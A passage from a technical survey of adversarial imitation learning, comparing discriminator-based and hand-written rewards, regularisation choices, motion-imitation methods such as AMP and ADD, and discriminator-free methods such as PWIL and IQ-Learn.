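If $D$ is one half everywhere, an agent that falls at once and an agent that never falls both collect 0.69 per step forever, or 69 after discounting at 0.99, so the constant reward no longer favours either. Any remaining preference depends on the demonstrations. If the expert never falls, the demonstrations contain no absorbing states, so $D$ is near zero there and falling forfeits all later reward. If the expert finishes quickly, the demonstrations contain many absorbing states, and if $D$ rises to 0.9 there, reaching the absorbing state yields up to 230, compared with 69 for staying where $D$ is one half.

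Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and GAIL's formula, the agent failed completely without absorbing states, while DAC learned quickly. The fix still needs some human knowledge, because an episode that stops at a time limit has not really ended, and someone has to tell the program which episodes stopped that way and which ended in success or failure.

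### Half a million agents

Each of these papers changed several things at once and tuned its own method. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) instead implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. It is the largest controlled study of these methods. Five of the ten tasks involved moving a simulated body, such as Hopper or Humanoid. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail, with the door and hammer tasks each having one version with recordings of a trained agent and another with recordings of people. Every task had 11 demonstrations, and training used only every twentieth state-action pair.

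For each option, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of performance among all agents that used it. This is roughly the performance to expect from the best of 13 random attempts at tuning the other settings. They average performance over all of training, which favours methods that learn fast.

The study confirmed the survival bias. Without absorbing states, GAIL's formula did much better than the others on the five tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer, but adding absorbing states removed this advantage. With absorbing states, AIRL's formula was best on every task with recordings of trained agents, and $\log D$ was only marginally worse. The three off-policy algorithms compared were about equally good and needed far less practice than PPO. In most environments, never deleting anything from the replay buffer worked best.

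Rescaling each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a choice that papers seldom discuss, could improve or ruin performance, often by more than a change of reward formula or learning algorithm. Whether it was better to compute the scale from the expert's data or the learner's depended on the task.

A discriminator with a single hidden layer was best on all ten tasks. AIRL's separate shaping term made little difference, and AIRL's use of the policy's action probabilities hurt performance, mainly with an off-policy algorithm. Neither result is evidence against using AIRL for its original purpose, which was to find a reward that transfers.

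Orsini and colleagues also compared seven ways to restrain the discriminator. *Spectral normalisation*, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge differences between inputs, worked best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout (switching off random inputs and units during training) and weight decay (shrinking the weights at every step) did nearly as well. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning but were rarely used in adversarial imitation. Both had to be strong, with dropout of 50% on the inputs and 75% on the hidden units. On the four easiest bodies, agents did excellently without any explicit restraint.

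The learning rate partly explains that last result. Without a constraint inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns this slowly is unlikely to memorise the demonstrations or improve much faster than the policy.

### Recordings of people

Several findings reversed when the demonstrations came from people. The table compares the two kinds of recording.

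| Choice | Recordings of trained agents | Recordings of people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
| Best input for the discriminator | States and actions, on most tasks | States only |
| Width of the hidden layer | Matters little unless very small | Narrow layers clearly better |
| Best restraint with other settings tuned | Spectral normalisation among the best | PUGAIL |

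PUGAIL treats the learner's data as unlabelled rather than certainly bad, because some of it may already look like the expert's.

One likely cause is that the learner could not match these recordings even in principle. People decided for themselves when the task was done, while every episode of the learner lasted exactly 200 steps. AIRL's formula corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence that becomes infinite if the learner visits any state the expert never visits. GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, which also limits the penalty for an unavoidable mismatch. Orsini and colleagues only suspect this explanation, and they had human recordings for only two environments. Some of the hammer recordings were probably also failures. Still, nearly all the benchmark results in this field, including those of GAIL and DAC on locomotion tasks, use recordings of trained agents.

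### Does the reward have to be smooth?

Blondé and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion about restraints a year earlier. They held that off-policy adversarial imitation works only if the reward is locally Lipschitz, so that its slope stays within a limit. They imposed this with a gradient penalty,

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{s,a} D(s,a)\| - k)^2\big],$$

which the discriminator pays whenever the slope of its output differs from $k$.

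A simple bound shows why slope matters to a critic. Suppose the reward changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance between two states, and following the policy for one step multiplies that distance by at most $C$. The two returns then differ, per unit of initial distance, by at most

$$\delta\,(1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma C}, \qquad \gamma C < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the return can be up to 100 times as steep as the reward. At $C = 1.005$ the factor is about 198, and above about 1.01 the factor has no limit. A reward with sharp peaks can therefore produce a return that no critic fits well.

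In experiments on SAM, agents trained without the gradient penalty collected barely any reward. Spectral normalisation alone improved this slightly, and adding noise to the expert's labels improved it more, but only agents trained with the penalty came near the expert's performance. On-policy GAIL, however, learned well without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it learned faster without it.

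Orsini and colleagues then obtained excellent results on the same locomotion tasks, using off-policy learning without any explicit limit on how sharply the network's output can change. They note that Blondé and colleagues had tested only one configuration of the other settings. In a later revision, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also impose such a limit, so the success of these methods supports their view. That is a fair reply for agents trained with those methods, but it doesn't explain the results of agents trained with no limit.

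The two studies are easier to reconcile if stability depends on the slope of the reward and the gradient penalty is one way to control that slope. A tiny learning rate may keep the discriminator smooth for as long as training lasts. Blondé and colleagues limited their claim of necessity to their own experimental setting, and it may well be true in a setting with a faster discriminator. An explicit restraint on the discriminator is useful when a large search over learning rates is impractical, because most such restraints made performance much less sensitive to the learning rate. The theory of Zhou and colleagues also supports using a restraint, since it predicts that a penalty on the reward speeds up learning.

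### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon had expected GAIL to need much less practice if it started from a cloned policy. Orsini and colleagues found that the cloned policy usually performed well at first but soon deteriorated, leaving only a small overall gain on most tasks.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why. After $K$ rounds of training, part of their bound on the learner's shortfall is

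$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\text{gap under the true reward} - \text{gap under the starting reward}\Big],$$

where each gap is the expert's return minus the cloned policy's. Cloning improves the policy, but the reward still starts out random, so the second gap can be anything. Dividing by $K$ makes the error fade over many rounds, but it can be large in the early ones, which is when the cloned policy deteriorates.

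Xu and colleagues address this by taking the starting reward from the clone too. If the expert prefers better actions in the entropy-regularised way, the logarithm of the expert's action probability equals the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies, so their method, CoPT-AIL, unlike AIRL, doesn't have to separate the true reward from the shaping. One round of cloning therefore provides both a policy and a reward. They prove a better bound for CoPT-AIL than for training from scratch, and it outperformed existing adversarial methods in their experiments. But the starting reward is only as good as the clone, so it offers little guidance in states far from the recordings.

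### A reward formula written by a language model

All the formulas so far come from a person's choice of divergence. Chirra and colleagues let a program search for a better one. They began with four known formulas and gave pairs of them, with their scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote new candidates as code. Each candidate then trained a policy on a small version of the video game Space Invaders. Its score was the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

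$$r(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big], \qquad x = \log\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

The resulting method is called DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning). In terms of $D$, the formula simplifies to $D^3/(D^2 + (1-D)^2)$. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and stays very small until the learner's behaviour is fairly convincing. During training, most of the learner's steps had $x$ between −1 and 0, while values near −2 were typical of random behaviour. GAIL's reward is 5.5 times as large at $x = 0$ as at $x = -2$, while DAIL's is more than 100 times as large.

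On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the return by 12.5%. It also did better on two other small games and, on average, on a set of locomotion tasks, though AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median on those tasks. The games favour long survival and DAIL's reward is always positive, so its lead over AIRL's formula in the games may partly come from survival bias. GAIL's formula has the same bias, so the comparison with GAIL is more informative.

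Limiting the reward's size explains only part of the gain. In the study by Orsini and colleagues, clipping large rewards slightly improved results with GAIL's formula and did not improve them with AIRL's or $\log D$. It helped greatly only with the FAIRL formula, $-x e^x$, which is −20 at $D = 0.9$ and −455 at $D = 0.99$. Chirra and colleagues also tested the two factors of their own formula separately. Both stay between 0 and 1, but both did worse than their product, so the shape of the curve matters too.

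The advantage also depends on how the discriminator is restrained. The table shows average scores on the three games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Restraint on the discriminator | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

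DAIL did better in three of five cases. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the 2021 study, was by far the worst for GAIL here, even though Chirra and colleagues used that study's settings. Recommendations from continuous-control tasks evidently don't carry over to games without new tuning. DAIL's reward formula also doesn't correspond to any known divergence, so training with it isn't guaranteed to lead to the expert's behaviour.

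### Fewer moving parts

Two recent methods are designed to steady training by letting less of the system change at once. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) replaces the separate discriminator with fixed reward values in the critic's targets, 0 for the expert's steps and $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, for the learner's. On a simulated two-legged walker, the method reached the expert's level within 200,000 practice steps, while GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off lower. The test covered one environment with 100 demonstrations, and returns still varied widely during training. It also compared an off-policy method with an on-policy one, so the reduction in practice steps may come mostly from the replay buffer, as it did for DAC.

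*TAD* (2026) keeps the discriminator but reuses less experience. It trains vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The discriminator learns from stored experience, while the policy learns only from its latest batch of practice, with rewards that stay fixed for that batch. This requires somewhat more practice, but it keeps the reward from changing in the middle of an update.

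### The choices that remain

With a discriminator, the designer doesn't have to specify features such as speed or lane position, but still has to make many other choices. Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50, including the reward formula and the discriminator's inputs, input scaling, width, learning rate and regularization. Many of these choices determine which rewards the network can learn in practice, so they limit the reward class much as a list of features does. They are harder to judge in advance than features, because a driver can say whether following distance matters but not whether dropout should be 50%.

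Some of these decisions draw directly on knowledge of the task. Sohm and colleagues froze their Klask robot's discriminator whenever it became too accurate, and they also gave extra weight to the moments when a goal was scored. Using an absorbing state likewise depends on knowing why episodes end.

The designer also needs a way to compare settings. Orsini and colleagues ranked theirs by the environment's true reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without. The discriminator's statistics are a poor substitute. In the Klask experiments its loss stayed steady while the robot played badly, and *TAD* also warns that discriminator accuracy and success at the task can diverge. Chirra and colleagues avoided the true reward by measuring the distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. But a person has to choose how to measure the distance between two states, just as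 Abbeel and Ng had to choose the scale of their features.

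## Motion imitation for animated characters and robots

Animators and roboticists often start from motion capture, a recording of how a person or an animal moved. A designer can use the recording to write a reward that measures how far a simulated body is from the recorded one at each moment. This reward works well enough to compete with a discriminator, so this field has unusually direct comparisons between the two.

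### A reward for following a clip

The usual hand-written choice is a *tracking reward*. The program plays a reference clip alongside the simulation, compares the two bodies at every step, and adds up several terms:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i \exp\big(-\alpha_i\,\|\hat x_{i,t} - x_{i,t}\|^2\big).$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is one group of measurements of the simulated body, such as its joint rotations, and $\hat x_{i,t}$ is the same group in the clip. Each exponential is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the scale $\alpha_i$. The weight $w_i$ determines how much the term counts.

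The reward formula that DeepMimic established in 2018 has five terms. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov et al., 2025) lists the settings used for a simulated humanoid and for a simulated robot with a different build.

| Term | Humanoid: weight, scale | Robot: weight, scale |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 1 |
| Joint velocities | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.01 |
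| Velocity of the pelvis | 0.15, 5 | 0.5, 10 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.1, 1 | 0.15, 1 |
| Centre of mass | 0.15, 10 | 0.1, 10 |

Six of the ten numbers changed between the two bodies, and each joint also has its own weight. Rewards for real robots usually need more terms. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds nine penalties to the tracking reward for a humanoid robot, including ones for unwanted contacts, sliding feet and large torques.

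The scales matter as much as the weights. Suppose the centre of mass is 20 cm from where it should be. With a scale of 10, its term is 0.67, so reducing the error clearly raises the reward. With a scale of 75, the term is 0.05, so a policy early in training gets almost no reward from it until it is already close. With a scale of 0.1, the term is 0.996, so the error barely lowers the reward. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues tried six settings on more than an hour of motion. The setting with a scale of 75, whose other scales were also mostly steep, learned slowly but eventually tracked accurately. The setting with a scale of 0.1 did badly on every measure. Equal weights, with every scale at 1, gave accurate positions but visibly jittery movement.

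A tracking reward also has to compare the character with the right moment of the clip, so the policy receives either a clock or the target pose as an extra input. When there are many clips, another program has to pick which one to follow. The character then has trouble departing from that clip when its task requires it.

### A discriminator for style

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the tracking reward with a discriminator that needs neither hand-set error weights nor a clock. The name stands for adversarial motion priors. Motion capture records how a body moved but not the commands that moved it, so the discriminator receives pairs of successive states, $(s,s')$, instead of states and actions. Its output is an unbounded score $d$ rather than a probability. Training pulls the score towards 1 on pairs from the clips and towards −1 on pairs from the policy:

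$$\min_d\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\big[(d-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(d+1)^2\big] + \frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\big[\|\nabla d\|^2\big].$$

The squared errors replace GAIL's logarithmic loss, which gives the policy little to learn from once the discriminator is confident. The last term, with $w_{\text{gp}} = 10$, is a gradient penalty that flattens the score around the recorded motion. Peng and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that this penalty mattered most. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training.

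The score then becomes a *style reward* between 0 and 1:

$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - \tfrac14(d-1)^2\big].$$

Without the gradient penalty, the best score for a fixed policy is $d = 2D-1$, where $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the clips. Substituting this gives $r^S = 1-(1-D)^2$, which is 0 at $D=0$, 0.75 at $D=\tfrac12$ and 1 at $D=1$. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, has no upper limit.

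The style reward describes how to move but not what to achieve. AMP therefore adds a hand-written task reward $r^G$, for example for moving at a required speed in a required direction:

$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S.$$

Both weights were 0.5 in all the tasks. In InfoGAIL's driving experiments, the demonstrations already covered the whole task, and a hand-written reward term corrected the imitator. AMP's task reward, by contrast, can reward behavior that none of the motion clips contain.

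The largest dataset held 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight people. A humanoid trained on it walked when the required speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although the task reward did not mention gaits. When the clips contained only walking, the character never ran, and its task score fell from 0.90 to 0.46 out of 1. In another test, every clip showed either walking or punching, and the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. A tracking reward would first have needed a reference motion that combined the two.

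### Where tracking stayed more accurate

Peng and colleagues also trained AMP on single clips without a task reward, and compared it with DeepMimic-style tracking. They measured error as the average distance between each joint and its position in the clip, relative to the pelvis. AMP doesn't synchronize the character's motion with the clip, so they first stretched or compressed time to line up the two motions. The table shows a selection of the errors in centimetres.

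| Motion | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Humanoid, run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Humanoid, back-flip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Humanoid, front-flip | 27.8 | 42.5 |
| Humanoid, side-flip | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| Humanoid, spin | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Dog, trot | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Tyrannosaur, turn | 9.8 | 28.4 |

Tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 motions, all but the side-flip and the spin. It also generally learned faster. Peng and colleagues call the two methods comparable in quality, which may be true of how the motions look, but tracking measured better even after the correction for timing.

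On the front-flip, the AMP character shuffled forwards and never flipped. Like GAIL's reward, the style reward is never negative, so it favours staying upright over risking a fall. Tracking methods can avoid this problem by ending the episode when the pose strays too far from the clip. AMP can't use that rule because it has no target pose to compare with the character's.

AMP also tends to imitate only part of a varied dataset, a failure known as *mode collapse*. To counter this, several successors give the policy a code and, like InfoGAIL, reward it for behaviour from which the code can be inferred.

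### Thirteen terms or a few seconds of a dog

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested AMP against a hand-designed reward on a task where the exact motion did not matter. The A1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. They trained policies in simulation with the same kind of task reward and three treatments of style:

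- no style reward at all
- 13 hand-designed terms from an existing system, including penalties for torque, sudden changes of action, collisions and tilting, and a bonus for long steps
- AMP's style reward, learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd

The clips showed the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. Escontrela and colleagues fitted them to the robot's body by calculating joint angles that put its feet in corresponding places. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35. Training ran for 4 billion steps, or 4.2 years of simulated time, and took 16 hours on a single graphics processor. The policy made 30 decisions a second, at which rate the recordings amount to about 135 steps, so training used about 30 million steps for each step of demonstration.

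The *cost of transport* in the table is the mechanical power used, divided by the robot's weight times its speed. Lower is better.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached: AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed reached: 13 terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached: no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport: AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
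| Cost of transport: 13 terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport: no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy without a style reward followed the commands best, but it moved by vibrating its legs violently, and the team judged it too dangerous to run on the real robot. Both style rewards removed the vibration but made the policy slightly less accurate. On average, the policy trained with AMP moved 0.06 metres per second too slowly, and the one trained with the hand-designed reward moved 0.06 metres per second too fast. The AMP policy used 21% to 32% less energy for the same weight and distance.

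Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy saving to the dog, whose gaits evolution has made efficient. That explanation limits what can be concluded about adversarial training from the result. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, warn that energy efficiency often reflects the recordings rather than the algorithm, and a tracking reward might have copied the same efficient gaits. The comparison also used one fixed set of weights for the 13 terms, with a very small penalty on torque. Still, AMP saved energy without anyone having to specify a penalty for using it.

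The AMP policy also worked on the physical robot. It changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, and it steered through a course with sharp turns. During training, Escontrela and colleagues varied the friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors, and randomly disturbed its velocity. Li and colleagues argue that precautions like these determine whether a policy transfers to hardware, and that transfer is not intrinsically connected to the choice between a discriminator and a hand-written reward.

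### What a person still chooses

Peng and colleagues gave AMP's discriminator only selected features of the body's state: the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the velocities, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground instead. In principle, the discriminator could have inferred the velocities from two successive poses, but in practice it needed them as inputs.

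Li and colleagues compare choosing the discriminator's inputs to choosing the terms of a hand-written reward. The discriminator misses important differences if it has too few inputs and overfits if it has too many. They also point out that the size of each input acts as an implicit weight, because a neural network is more sensitive to inputs with larger values.

Designers also set the task reward and its balance with style by hand. In *Manipulate as Human*, for example, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) taught a seven-joint robot arm to hammer a nail. People swing a hammer back before they strike, which is hard to write into a reward. The recordings were five video clips, each under a second long, of two people hammering. Software located the people's joints, and the experimenters mapped these directly to joints of the arm. The task reward grew with the force of the blow up to a set limit, and added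 a much smaller amount for bringing the hammer close to the nail.

In simulation, the AMP-trained arm delivered 1.7 times the impulse of an arm trained on the task reward alone, and 1.8 times that of a planned path. Only these ratios are usable, because the reported impulse of 4,238 kg·m/s is implausibly large, about that of a small car at 15 km/h. The path of the arm's end was also much closer to the human one, at a distance of 0.29 compared with 1.36 without the style reward. The experiment shows that a style reward can add something useful that the task reward left out. Ma and colleagues did not test a tracking reward, so we can't tell from their results whether a discriminator was the best way to add it.

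The stated weights were 0.6 for the task reward and 0.4 for the style reward. But the force term had its own weight of 100,000 inside the task reward, so a full-strength blow earned 60,000, while the style reward could add at most 61 over the longest possible episode. Style therefore has almost no influence on whether the arm hits the nail. It can still determine which of two blows scores higher when both reach the force limit, which may be all that was needed here.

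### Learning the weights of the tracking errors

The adversarial differential discriminator, or ADD, which Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues introduced, keeps the clock and the errors of a tracking reward but removes the hand-set weights. At each step, the program subtracts the character's features from those of the clip to get a list of errors, $\Delta$. The discriminator learns to tell this list from a list of zeros, which would mean perfect tracking:

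$$\max_D\; \log D(0) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log(1-D(\Delta))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|\nabla D(\Delta)\|^2\big].$$

The reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta))$, as in GAIL. The discriminator's only positive example is the list of zeros. The last term, a gradient penalty, keeps the discriminator from giving 1 to exactly zero error and 0 to everything else, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from. AMP applies its gradient penalty to the recorded motion, but the equivalent in ADD would cover only a single point, the list of zeros. Applying the penalty to the policy's errors worked much better.

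As the character reduces some errors, the discriminator puts more weight on those that remain. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to fit a curve that oscillates increasingly fast from left to right. As the network learned the easy part on the left, the discriminator put more weight on errors farther to the right. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 adversary also reweighted features that a person had chosen, but it compared averages over whole drives. ADD compares the character with the clip at every moment and can combine the errors nonlinearly.

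The next table gives position errors in centimetres. AMP's errors are larger here than in its own paper, at least partly because this measure includes the pelvis's position in the world, which AMP's discriminator does not receive.

| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 13.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run | 16.3 | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| Back-flip | 26.7 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| Side-flip | 38.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
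| Roll | 14.1 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Vault over two boxes | 21.4 | 22.3 | 3.0 |
| 47 minutes of dance | 29.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 91 minutes of mixed motion | 43.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ADD had a lower position error than DeepMimic on nine of the 15 tests, the same error on one and a higher error on five. It matched joint velocities better on 13, which makes motion smoother. On the vault, DeepMimic's character tripped over the boxes and then ran on the spot, while ADD's cleared them.

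ADD did worst on running, where its error was more than ten times DeepMimic's. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues suspect that the pelvis's position, which is only three numbers in a long list, gets too little weight, and that the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from correcting this. A designer could raise that weight directly in a tracking reward. ADD also failed to roll. Its character lay down and got up again instead.

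The comparison put DeepMimic at a disadvantage because the experimenters, to treat all three methods alike, switched off the rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference motion. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework that includes all three methods, normally uses this rule for both DeepMimic and ADD. It reports that the rule substantially improves accuracy and makes training runs more consistent. Some of DeepMimic's failures on acrobatic clips may therefore come from the missing rule rather than from its reward weights.

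Training on a single clip took about 9 hours with ADD, 12 with AMP and 6.5 with DeepMimic, for roughly the same amount of practice. ADD therefore needs more computing time than DeepMimic, but it saves the designer time. Some hand-set weighting remained, because when the experimenters added a steering task, they put the steering errors into the same list and multiplied them by 50.

ADD can also work without a motion clip if a designer supplies target values. In simulated training on the Go1, another four-legged robot, ADD balanced 12 objectives, including commanded speed, torque and the time each foot spends in the air. The robot followed speed commands slightly less well than with a carefully tuned hand-written reward, but it kept its body steadier and moved more smoothly. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes using ADD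 on a simulated human body driven by muscles, which has so many joints and body segments that weighting their errors by hand would be laborious.

### Back to tracking, and mixtures of the two

Many humanoid robot systems have returned to hand-written tracking rewards. Li and colleagues list more than a dozen such systems for characters and robots, including H2O and HumanPlus, in which a humanoid copies a person's movements. They attribute the return mainly to unstable training, overconfident discriminators and mode collapse in adversarial methods. Tracking has also improved, because the policy now often receives the target pose or a compact learned description of the motion, which lets one policy follow many clips and move smoothly between them. A designer who sees a fault in the motion can adjust the reward term responsible. It is still difficult to make a tracking policy depart from the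 clip when the task requires it.

Other systems combine learned and hand-specified rewards. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023) trains a policy on both at once and attributes part of the stability of its adversarial training to the detailed guidance from the tracking terms.

PDM uses a tracking reward to produce better demonstrations for a discriminator. When software fits human motion to a robot's body, the result often contains feet that slide or sink into the floor, and movements that the motors cannot produce. A discriminator can use these faults to tell the recordings from the robot's motion however well the robot moves, so the style reward stays low and uninformative. PDM therefore trains two policies side by side in the same simulator. The first learns to follow the clips using a hand-written tracking reward. The second receives a task reward plus a discriminator's reward for moving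 like the first. The discriminator therefore compares motions that obey the same physics, and the second policy needs neither a clip nor a clock after training.

The discriminator's reward in PDM is

$$r = \tfrac14\Big(\max\Big[\log\tfrac{D}{1-D},\,-2\Big] + 2\Big),$$

which is AIRL's formula, cut off below −2 and shifted so that it is never negative and gives the policy no reason to end episodes early. In simulations by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the discriminator did not become overconfident early in training. On a real humanoid weighing 42 kg, the second policy walked in the intended style, recovered from disturbances, climbed boxes of different heights and performed a flip on command.

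The amount of hand-written reward in PDM depended on the task. When learning to get up after a fall, the robot received task rewards only for an upright trunk and for standing, so the style came mainly from the discriminator. For walking and climbing stairs, Zhang, Luo and colleagues added hand-written style terms for foot clearance and the time each foot stays on the ground. In every real-robot experiment, both policies also had penalties on quantities such as torque and sudden changes of action, much like the penalties that Escontrela and colleagues had replaced with a few seconds of motion data from a dog.

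## Imitation rewards without a competing discriminator

Adversarial imitation could be unstable because a network must learn a reward from a handful of demonstrations, because the policy it scores is changing at the same time, or both. Three methods help separate these causes because each drops the trained discriminator but keeps something it provided. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) calculates its reward from a rule fixed before training begins. IQ-Learn allows rewards as flexible as GAIL's, but represents both the reward and the policy with a single function. Successor Feature Matching (SFM) learns features with a neural network and calculates their weights with a formula.

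### Matching each step to a recorded one

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn the learner's distribution of states and actions into the expert's. InfoGAIL trained a discriminator to approximate this distance, while PWIL computes the movement directly, without a network.

Picture each of the expert's $D$ recorded state-action pairs as a hole with room for $1/D$ of a load of soil, and each of the learner's $T$ steps as a pile of $1/T$. Finding the cheapest way to fill the holes requires knowing the whole episode, because a later pile may suit a hole better. PWIL doesn't wait. It moves each pile into the nearest holes that still have room, which gives an upper bound on the true distance. In the experiments, the bound was close to the true value. If a step's soil costs $c$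 to move, the reward is

$$r = 5\exp\left(-\frac{5T}{\sqrt n}\,c\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of state and action measurements.

Suppose speed is the only measurement, the expert's four recorded speeds are 50, 50, 70 and 70 km/h, and an episode lasts two steps. PWIL then matches each step to two recordings, using each recording once with weight $\tfrac14$. It divides differences by the standard deviation in the demonstrations, here 10 km/h, so a learner at 55 is 0.5 units from the recordings at 50. The weighted distance for the first step is $2 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which gives a reward of 0.41. The second step must be matched to the recordings at 70, because those at 50 are already used. If the learner stays at 55, it is 1.5 units away, so the weighted distance rises to 0.75 and the reward drops to 0.003. Speeding up to 65 would have earned 0.41 again.

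The reward for a given speed therefore depends on what the learner did earlier in the episode, but the rule for computing it stays the same throughout training. When Dadashi and colleagues removed the limit on how much of the learner's behaviour could be matched to each expert example, performance fell significantly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah. Without that limit, a learner could earn full reward by repeating one small part of the expert's behaviour.

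### Choosing the distance

PWIL needs no list of features, but a person has to decide how to measure the distance between two state-action pairs. One such decision is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation in the expert data. If the expert's speed has a standard deviation of 10 km/h and its lane position has one of 0.2 metres, a 10 km/h difference in speed counts as much as a 0.2 metre difference in lane position. Anything the expert happens to hold steady gets a large weight, whether or not it matters to the task. Without this rescaling, performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper.

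For camera images, Dadashi and colleagues learned the distance. They tested this on a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, using 25 human demonstrations. Before practice began, they trained a network to turn each frame into 32 numbers, so that corresponding moments in different recordings ended up close together. The network learned the features used for the reward, but it was never trained against the policy. The reward was based on distances between these numbers, and the agent had no access to the expert's actions. It learned to open the door consistently within 1.5 million steps.

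On six simulated control tasks, PWIL's final return was higher than DAC's on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, similar on Walker and lower on Reacher. On Humanoid, its return averaged more than 7,000 using only every twentieth step of a single demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues note that a score of 5,000, which other papers treat as success, corresponds to standing, while their agent ran.

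PWIL's reward has only two settings to tune. DAC did badly on Humanoid despite a search over 729 combinations of settings, only seven of which averaged above 1,000. The search may have missed the best settings, because it tried no discriminator learning rate below $10^{-4}$. Orsini and colleagues later found that $10^{-6}$ worked best for discriminators without a constraint inside the network.

However, DAC and PWIL differed in more than their rewards. DAC used TD3, while PWIL used D4PG, another off-policy algorithm, and began with 50,000 expert steps in its replay buffer. Without those steps, PWIL did significantly worse on Walker and Ant. With TD3, PWIL still reached expert-like returns on four tasks, but not on Humanoid, and its results on Walker varied widely between runs.

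### One function for reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, kept the unrestricted reward class and removed the separate reward network. Their method relies on a property of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which is that the best policy follows directly from the critic $Q$:

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a').$$

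$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Rearranging the critic's usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives the reward that a critic implies:

$$r_Q(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

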